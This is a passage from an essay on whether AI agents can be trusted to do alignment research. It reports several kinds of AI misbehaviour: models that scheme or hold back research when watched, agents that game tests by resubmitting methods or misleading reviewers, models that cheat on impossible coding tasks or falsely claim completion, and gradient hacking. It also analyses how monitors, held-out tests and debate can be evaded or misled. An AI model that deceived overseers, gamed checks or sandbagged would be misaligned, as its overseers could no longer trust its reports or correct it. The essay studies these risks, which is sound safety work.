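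This is a strong reply if trust built on the first kind of task carries over to the second. It would not carry over if a model behaved differently when it thought someone could check its work. Carlsmith calls this kind of deliberate deception scheming, and treats it as a separate danger that requires higher standards of evaluation. A scheming model might also hold back good research it could do, and reviewing its finished papers would not reveal this.

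The test-recognition case suggests that a conceptual question can become empirical. The idea that a model may be behaving well because it recognizes a test began as a conceptual point. It became empirical once people worked out that they could check it by adding a sentence to a prompt or comparing the model's behavior in tests and in real use. Some conceptual research may therefore be valuable mainly because it leads to an experiment, which people can judge by the usual standards. Other questions, such as what it would mean for a system far more capable than people to be aligned, may never lead to an experiment that anyone can safely run.

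### Does automated research collapse into human research?

*Automation collapse* questions how much automation can save even on the empirical side. It compares three ways of developing a method for making AI systems safe:

1. People write the method, and AI fills in details.
2. AI invents the method, and people check it by testing the systems it produces.
3. AI invents the method, and people check the method itself, including the AI's explanation of why it works.

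The second level seems to save the most human effort, because nobody has to understand the method. But people then need a reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe system. Suppose an agent invents a training method and every model trained with it passes. The method may have made the models safe, or it may have taught them to recognise tests, and the results would look the same. To rule out the latter, people need either to understand the method, which takes them to the third level, or to have a good argument that the agent, training and tests together would expose such a model. Someone with that argument has in effect written a safety method themselves and left the details to AI, which is the first level.

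*Automation collapse* concludes that such a scheme needs as much scrutiny as a method written by people. It says developers should write down the argument for the scheme before they start, and ask whether that argument supports something simpler. If the argument depends on an agent's ability to find situations that expose bad behaviour, they could train a model just to search for those situations, instead of giving an agent free use of a laboratory. Weaker models might be enough, and people could analyse and contain them more easily.

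The best reply is to accept the argument and point out that automation still saves a lot of work. One good argument for trusting a set of tests can cover thousands of methods, so people do the hard thinking once and agents do the searching. *Automation collapse* grants that a collapsed scheme might make progress much faster. But the saving lasts only as long as the argument for trusting the tests holds, and an agent that searches hard for high scores is also searching for weaknesses in the tests. Each new kind of method may require checking again whether the old tests would catch its failures.

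In a comment on the essay, a reader asks why the third level doesn't collapse too, and another comment partly answers this. People can learn about a process by examining its design or observing its results, but either way they need an argument that what they see is a sign of safety. If an AI's written explanation persuades a reviewer, somebody still has to explain why persuading that reviewer is good evidence, so the third level moves the burden to human judgement without removing it.

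### Plausible but worthless research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people pay too much attention to scheming. In a 2025 essay, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argues that a more likely route to disaster is "slop", work that looks right but isn't. A laboratory asks its AI systems how to align much stronger ones, gets an answer in which nobody there can find a flaw, and relies on it to build the stronger systems. This can happen without any AI intending harm, if training rewards answers people like and people can't tell a real solution from a convincing but wrong one.

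Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the worthless ones. They accept 9 sound proposals and 198 worthless ones, so only about 4% of what they accept is sound. If training on reviewers' approval makes worthless proposals convincing enough that reviewers accept 60% of them, the share drops to 1.5%. Generating more proposals doesn't change either percentage. A second check as accurate as the first would raise the 4% to 17%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first reviewers'.

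When Si and colleagues had people try out model-written ideas, the ideas lost their appeal, which is a mild example of what Wentworth fears. His argument is weaker in cases like this, though, because 100 hours of experiments revealed the problem. It applies mainly to research that nobody can try out until it is too late.

The best general reply comes from Carlsmith's essay, which argues that many people have strong reasons to solve evaluation problems because these also slow down the use of AI to make AI more capable and to automate other valuable work. He admits that this is limited comfort, because mistakes may matter less in those other fields and the solutions may come too late. A more specific reply is that people can measure slop when no deception is involved. They can give agents conceptual problems with known but unpublished answers, see how often the agents produce convincing wrong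 answers, and adjust their trust accordingly. This assumes that agents work on such problems as they would on real ones, which is again doubtful because they may recognize the tests. It also helps only if the known problems resemble the ones that matter.

### Rivals or stages?

So far the three accounts have explained different parts of how hypotheses are developed. This suggests that they describe stages, in which sampling generates hypotheses, abduction decides which to pursue, and refutation provides the justification. The robot scientist Adam, for example, combined abduction and refutation without conflict.

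Some evidence suggests that scientists use AI differently at different stages of research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the model to propose something. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The messages show how scientists choose to divide the work, but not which division leads to the most discoveries.

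The accounts still conflict on whether scientists should prefer probable hypotheses and whether an idea's origin matters, so they can't simply be stages of one process. For a laboratory, though, the most important disagreement is about where extra effort would help most, and experiments could settle that.

In one experiment, agents would get a model with a planted fault, such as behaving well only when it sees a particular sign that it is being tested, along with logs that contain a clue. Different teams would get different amounts of help, and the amount at which they begin to succeed would show what had been holding them back.

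| Help given | If agents start to succeed here, the main obstacle was |
|---|---|
| Many more samples from varied starting points | Sampling too narrowly |
| Someone points out the odd result | Noticing the anomaly |
| Someone adds the right hypothesis to a list of candidates | Thinking of the explanation |
| Someone supplies a test that separates the candidates | Designing the test |

Agents that fail even with the last kind of help are probably misreading the results.

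A second experiment would compare ways to spend a fixed budget. Each team would have either varied starting points or a single one, a required log of anomalies or none, and ordinary tests or better ones, which makes eight combinations. With ten teams for each combination, five agents to a team, 48 hours per run and $4 an hour for each agent, the agents' time would cost about $77,000, plus the cost of building the better tests. The researchers would judge every team on the same held-out test. If better tests help a lot and varied starting points don't, the result favours Popper's view of the bottleneck. If varied starting points help only the teams that also have better tests, ideas and tests are both in short supply, and the accounts describe stages.

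The answer may differ between kinds of research. On a problem with a good score, tests already exist, so variety among proposals might matter most. On an open-ended question, where Kirgis and colleagues found that agents proposed reasonable directions and then tested them badly, money for more proposals would probably be wasted. Planted faults are also limited to those people have already thought of. A harder test would use a failure that researchers had discovered in a real model but not yet published, and check whether agents given only the earlier evidence could find it.

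## When can an overseer trust a result without understanding the idea behind it?

If agents find a hypothesis nobody in the laboratory had thought of, the overseer has to decide whether to rely on it, perhaps before anyone understands it. People have faced this decision before. Galle didn't need to follow Le Verrier's calculation to look for Neptune, because he only had to know where to point the telescope. The prediction was also unlikely to be right by luck. A random point along the band of sky where the planets move would be within one degree of an unknown planet less than 1% of the time.

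But finding Neptune confirmed only part of what Le Verrier had claimed. He had overestimated the planet's distance from the Sun, so by Kepler's third law his planet would have taken about 216 years to complete an orbit, while the real one takes about 165. Anyone who trusted the whole orbit because it had correctly predicted the planet's position that night would have looked in the wrong place decades later.

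### Proofs, predictions and held-out tests

An overseer has the best reason to trust a result without understanding the idea behind it when a computer has checked the proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that language models sometimes write convincing but false proofs. A proof checker rejects these. The checker certifies only the formal statement, so the overseer still has to read that statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

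The definitions for the Exponential Time Hypothesis were manageable to read because computer scientists have standard ones for a 3-SAT puzzle and a step, but "safe" has no standard definition. Suppose an agent proves that a program never sends confidential data over a network. If the definition of "send" covers only the contents of messages, the program could still leak data through the timing of its messages, and the proof would still be correct. The overseer can test the definition by writing a program that leaks data in an obvious way and asking for a proof that it breaks the rule. This helps, but it catches only the leaks that the overseer has thought of.

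When proof isn't possible, a prediction recorded in advance can give the overseer some reason to trust a result, because the researcher can't adjust the idea afterwards to fit it. The overseer also needs to see the predictions that failed. If an agent makes 50 predictions that each have a 5% chance of coming true by luck, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will, so a single reported success is very weak evidence.

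Chen and colleagues used part of this safeguard in their August study. Each agent finalized a short paper about its method before any result came in, and a monitor rejected papers that differed materially from the code, so the agents couldn't invent a different rationale once they knew the score. But they didn't have to forecast the score, so the papers didn't test whether the agents understood why their methods worked. An overseer could ask for a forecast that would be unlikely to come true if the agent's explanation were wrong. For example, an agent that claims to have made a model more honest might predict the improvement in a language absent from the training data.

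A held-out test shows whether an improvement carries over to cases the agents couldn't tune their method to. This works only if the agents can't see the test or influence the scoring. Chen and colleagues had the operating system block access to the held-out data, and after each run a monitor searched the agents' actions and reasoning for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer of the proposal, with some cases counted more than once. Cheating got a method into the top three only once, through a resubmission.

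These numbers are reassuring, but the monitor could count only the cheating it detected, and it used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report.

Even an untouched test may measure the wrong thing. A good result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed, which is Mayo's condition for a severe test.

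### When nobody finds a rival

Sometimes there is no proof and no decisive experiment, but capable people have looked for a rival to a theory for years without finding one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, show that a Bayesian can treat this failure as evidence for the theory. The failure isn't something the theory predicts, so the support has to come indirectly, through the number of rivals that exist:

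1. If a theory has few possible rivals that fit the same data, it is more probable that scientists have already found one whose predictions will hold up.
2. If there are few rivals, it is also more probable that a search will find none.
3. A failed search therefore suggests that there are few rivals, and this raises the probability of the theory.

The proof assumes that the failed search affects confidence in the theory only by changing the estimate of how many rivals exist, and that the number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is. The proof holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain of it.

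Dawid and colleagues conclude only that a theory's predictions will probably hold up, not that the theory is true. They also count two theories as the same if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, for example, physicists were confident from this kind of argument that some version of the Higgs mechanism was right, but they did not particularly trust any one version.

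A search for rival theories may also fail because the problem is too hard for the searchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many. Its predictions have an 80% chance of holding up if it has no rivals and a 20% chance if it has many, so before the search their overall chance is 50%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that any rivals are beyond the searchers' abilities, and that a thorough search will find one if they aren't.

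When the search fails, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability that the theory is true rises from 50% to 60%. But the probability that the problem is too hard also rises to 67%, so the failure is stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for the searchers than that the theory is true. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and say that a convincing use of their argument has to show that the failure supports the theory more strongly.

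Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof guarantees some support but can't guarantee more than a negligible amount. A theory whose probability rises from 50% to 50.01% satisfies the theorem. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities needed for substantial support are plausible in a successful research field. This fits the original paper's suggestion that if theories of a certain kind have repeatedly predicted new results, scientists were probably not choosing among many equally good candidates, and a similar theory may have few rivals too.

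Dawid's reply is a reasonable defence for parts of physics. It helps much less with aligning systems more capable than people, because nobody has a record of successful predictions about such systems.

The argument is even weaker when one AI system does all the searching, since a rival that one copy can't reach because of its training may be out of reach for every copy. In the example, the theory's probability then stays at 60% whether ten copies search or ten thousand. If four searchers instead each have an independent 50% chance of being unable to reach the rivals, and all four fail to find one, the probability rises to 76%. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

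A failed search for a better method can wrongly suggest that none exists. In Chen and colleagues' work on power seeking, the usual search missed a much safer method that agents found once they had to propose surprising ones.

An overseer can at least measure how good the searcher is by testing it on problems that have known rival theories it hasn't seen. If it finds a rival in 90% of these problems, and would do equally well on the real one, a failed search raises the probability of the theory in the example to about 75%. But the test may overstate how often the searcher would find rivals that people haven't thought of, since it only includes ones they have.

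The argument can't be used for a model that behaves well in every test, because there is already a serious rival explanation for that behaviour, namely that the model recognises the tests.

### How sound-looking research could mislead everyone

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of AISI ask what happens when an overseer has to rely on a whole body of such results. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy that agent and it joins the research on its own successor.

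Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a plan could fail even if the agents are honest, because they could produce an assessment that convinces everyone but is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways it could fail, in which the agents sabotage the research or everyone knows that nobody has found a way to align the next agent.

Their argument starts from the premise that nobody can safely test whether a very capable agent is aligned by giving it a chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much evidence these proxies give about the very capable agent's alignment.

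Chen and colleagues' partial reply is that, for failures that already have benchmarks, researchers evaluate methods with tests chosen in advance, so flawed human judgement is less likely to let an error through. This holds for comparing methods on a benchmark, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark is a good proxy. In the sycophancy run that required surprising methods, for example, the benchmarks did not show that the winning method would behave worse than usual in conversation. The researchers noticed because they had a second proxy, the automated audit. With a more capable model, both proxies might be wrong in the same direction.

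Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is right, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't easily define what makes something a picture of a bus, for instance, but they recognise one when they see it. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the ether without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

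Tasks that look crisp can also require fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to build and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Each decision affects what the experiment can show.

One reply, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), is that evaluating research is easier than producing it. He calls this a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. It clearly holds for a 3-SAT puzzle, where anyone can check a proposed setting of the switches. Carlsmith's view that people are good at evaluating normal science gives some reason to think it holds for experiments too. But evaluating research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard. The experts who reviewed research ideas for Si and colleagues didn't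 have to invent any, yet they barely agreed on which ones were good.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect worse from agents. The most important is optimisation pressure, which also worries Wentworth. Training agents to win reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

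Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones. The reviewer accepts 45 sound ideas and 95 unsound ones, so 32% of the accepted ideas are sound. Now suppose developers tune the agents for approval until half of the unsound ideas pass. The reviewer then accepts the same 45 sound ideas and 475 unsound ones, so only 9% of the accepted ideas are sound. The reviewer hasn't changed, but the approval rate has risen from 14% to 52%, which could easily look like progress.

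A check that the agents weren't trained to pass can undo much of the damage. Suppose a held-out test passes 90% of sound ideas and 5% of unsound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Of the ideas that pass both checks, 63% are sound after the tuning, compared with 90% before it. This is a good reason to keep some tests out of training. Held-out tests don't help with the hard-to-supervise tasks, though, because there may be no such test for them.

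Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer checking the statistics might never look at the file name. Once somebody has noticed this kind of mistake, a simple program can search for it, but the first mistake of each kind is harder to catch. Models may also pick up on subtler clues, such as a writing style that reveals who wrote a test, and reviewers wouldn't know to check for them.

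Reviewers under pressure to read more papers will miss more mistakes, and some solutions may depend on concepts that people can't follow. An agent could also design a measure of alignment with a hidden flaw, and every method that other agents optimised against that measure would inherit the flaw.

Current models do make errors of the relevant kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of two models from April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still easy to catch. They forecast, with plausible reasons, that agents' undetected errors will be worse than people's. Nobody has tested this, because a test requires research problems with known answers that neither the agents nor the reviewers have seen.

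### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper it relies on is sound. Suppose ten studies each report a result that is three times as probable if the next agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the overseer can multiply the ratios to get 3^10, or 59,049. If all ten repeat the same evidence in different forms, that evidence counts only once, and the combined ratio is 3.

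Real studies are usually somewhere in between. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the human-like character it has taken on. Suppose this shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the experiments would look just as good for a scheming agent as for a safe one. The table starts from a 50% probability that the agent isn't scheming.

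| How the ten results are related | Combined ratio | Probability that the agent isn't scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| All depend on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false | About 10 | 91% |
| All repeat the same evidence | 3 | 75% |

In the middle row, more papers of the same kind would hardly help. A scheming agent would still produce all the good results at least a tenth as often as a safe one, so the ratio can't exceed 10. An overseer who wants more confidence has to test the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

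Agents make this problem worse because copies of one model share their training and its biases. Human reviewers share biases too. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others don't show up even when an overseer compares the papers in pairs. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records how each one lands and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

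Bowkis and colleagues mention several possible remedies. One is to use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as engineers do when they write safety cases for other technologies. These are worth using because they force people to write down the shared assumptions they know about, but they won't include a connection that nobody has thought of. Another is to ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers. Fewer papers have fewer connections, but the overseer then has to trust the agent's choice.

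A more ambitious idea is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People could read the new studies much more easily than the original research. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if the original papers all share an error, the new studies will probably reproduce it.

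### Learning from mistakes that nobody can afford

Physicists were wrong about the ether for decades, but they corrected the mistake because they could keep testing. Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get this chance. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error.

Charlie Griffin explains the difference in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in patients. A company that trains an AI system to make money can start with simulated trades, move on to real ones, and survive some losses. But researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence to see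 what it does. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly argues that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again, and that measures such as revenue eventually show whether they were right.

Leike responds that people only have to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, and that they can arrange the work to learn from each attempt. One of Griffin's readers adds that AI has improved quickly but continuously, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence about one should mostly apply to the next, and errors may show up while they are still small.

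This is the best reason to think that the plan could work, but it depends on behaviour changing as gradually as capability does. A small improvement might be enough for an agent to recognise a test that its predecessor mistook for real use. The agent might also learn to influence how training changes it (gradient hacking), which would simultaneously invalidate every paper that assumed it couldn't. Smaller steps also require more assessments. If each of ten assessments has an independent 5% chance of containing a disastrous error, the chance that none of them does is only about 60%.

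Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. One approach is to train them on similar tasks that people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better ones. But an agent trained this way learns what the existing tests measure, including their mistakes. To test whether the skill carries over, researchers could give agents the notes from projects completed too recently to be in their training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with what the projects found. The other approach is scalable oversight, which includes debate between AI systems. It usually breaks a hard question into easier ones, but existing methods don't deal well with answers that depend on each other.

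Therefore, how much an overseer needs to understand depends partly on what happens if the result is wrong. A laboratory that tries an unexplained training method on a small model in a sealed environment can discard the model if it misbehaves. If the same method is part of the case for giving a more capable agent control of the next round of research, the laboratory may not get a second attempt, so a good score on a held-out test isn't enough.

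## Can an overseer learn to understand an idea they could not have had?

When the stakes are too high to rely on test scores, an overseer has to judge the idea itself. How hard that is depends on why the overseer hadn't thought of it.

The overseer often already has every concept the idea uses. An astronomer who had never considered a planet beyond Uranus would have understood the suggestion at once and could have raised sensible objections. Anthropic's researchers likewise understood each step of overlap density, the training method they called alien.

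Other ideas depend on concepts the overseer lacks. Suppose someone had told an astronomer in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts because mass curves space and time. Given the right formula, the astronomer could have checked that it yields 43 arcseconds. But they couldn't have told whether the formula followed from the theory or its inventor had adjusted it to fit, as Hall adjusted his exponent. A Bayesian would have the same problem, because anyone can assign a prior to a new theory, but working out its likelihoods requires understanding it.

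People can learn concepts they lack, as physicists did with the geometry of curved spaces. Similarly, Ullman and colleagues' program learned the concept of a magnet from examples. It is less clear whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that an overseer can learn to understand such an idea comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became much stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contains many of the concepts human players use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early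 layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make it play so well. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method couldn't detect.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a set of weights on the numbers that the network computes for each position. Their search had four steps:

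1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something the program had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it rejected, and looked for weights that consistently told them apart, using as few of the numbers as possible. Suppose the network computes (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) for the preferred sequence and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 0.9 and 0.1, so they separate the two.
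3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights better than patterns from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

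About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived. Many of the others were probably concepts people already have or patterns that occur in only one position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked on three or four concepts each. They tried to solve puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

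| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

They solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since eight rises and two falls should give at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance.

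In a puzzle for one of the concepts the grandmasters studied, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, this let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

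Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and when to sacrifice a queen, but they would rarely combine the two like this. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn habits about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't share those habits. The concepts they taught therefore seem to lie somewhere between an unfamiliar combination of known ideas and something entirely new. They also say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and their method doesn't produce a written description. The grandmasters therefore learned to use an idea that nobody could fully state. Being able to use an idea is enough to win a game of chess, but an overseer may also have to explain why a training method is safe.

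The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues note. A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This is a fair standard in chess because AlphaZero's record of wins shows that its judgement is good. If an AI that does alignment research has no such record, someone who learns to agree with it might just be learning its mistakes.

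### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

Debate is meant to reduce how much an overseer has to understand. In the version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one wins. Training rewards the winner, which should favor honest answers if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a single step, which calls a library (code that other programmers wrote). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version. A person can settle this by looking up the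 version number, without reading the rest of the code. If the debaters halve the disputed part of an argument in each round, they need ten rounds to get from 1,024 steps to one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments with human judges, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. But later experiments with AI judges found no consistent benefit when the judge could see all the evidence. This is discouraging for overseers who lack a concept, because they may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

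Two newer studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues used scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

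| Subject | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser can persuade judges to abandon a correct answer. When Rahman and colleagues' judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end.

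Debate clearly did better, but the final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment was modest. Their percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Part of the rise may therefore reflect how badly the judges started. In another group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after a debate, and discussing the question with other judges added nothing. Combining judges' votes worked better, and accuracy reached 65.3% when more confident judges' votes had more weight.

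AI judges benefited less reliably. When Carro and colleagues gave them no beliefs to start from, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish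 a rule, but the need to check the critic's claims is a serious obstacle for human overseers too, because a person can't check a claim if they don't understand the concepts in it.

Judges can also be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to make the reader fixate on an early claim. This moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The researchers used only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may contain weaker manipulation. But training debaters to win would also favour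 whatever changes verdicts.

Google DeepMind met this problem when it trained models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. But in early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They accept that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining itself clearly. A debater that has to teach the judge a new concept would probably need more than 150 words.

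### When nobody can find the flaw

Breaking up an argument can also hide a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

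Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and Bob, the other debater, has to challenge one without knowing which it is. If he chooses correctly, Alice divides that claim's range into ten more, and he has to choose again. After six rounds, the chance that he has chosen correctly every time is one in a million. Asking Alice to be more precise wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. This is called an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have also appeared in experiments with people.

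Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate as a remedy. Instead of having to find the flaw, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, and she has to find a mistake in his probabilities. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a probability of 90%, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, which agrees with the quick test. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on getting the direction right and on the size of his error. She will usually choose a true claim, for which Bob's probability is only ten percentage points too low. If she obscures the argument again in the next round, his error will usually be about one point, so she gains very little.

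Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. For an honest Alice to win, she needs to know the answers to her own claims and to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend too precisely on any of its parts. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

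If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4% chance of changing. A derivation that needs all 100 of its steps is certain to fail if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, so its ρ is 100.

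The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it could block new theories, which may at first rest on one long derivation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made a similarly delicate mistake in their own work. An early version of their main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability, and three of them later found and fixed the error.

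Every debate also has to end with a question that the judge can answer. A judge can easily look up a version number, but may still be unable to tell whether a pattern of activity represents an intention to deceive, however many rounds of debate come first. Debate reduces how much an overseer has to check, but somebody still has to supply any missing concepts.

### What the model knows and what people would believe

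Another approach is to train a translator that reads the answer out of a model's internal state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this could go wrong. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the diamond seems safe after a thief has taken it. The system's internal state may still represent the theft. Developers therefore train a translator to answer "Is the diamond safe?" from that state, using cases where people know the answer.

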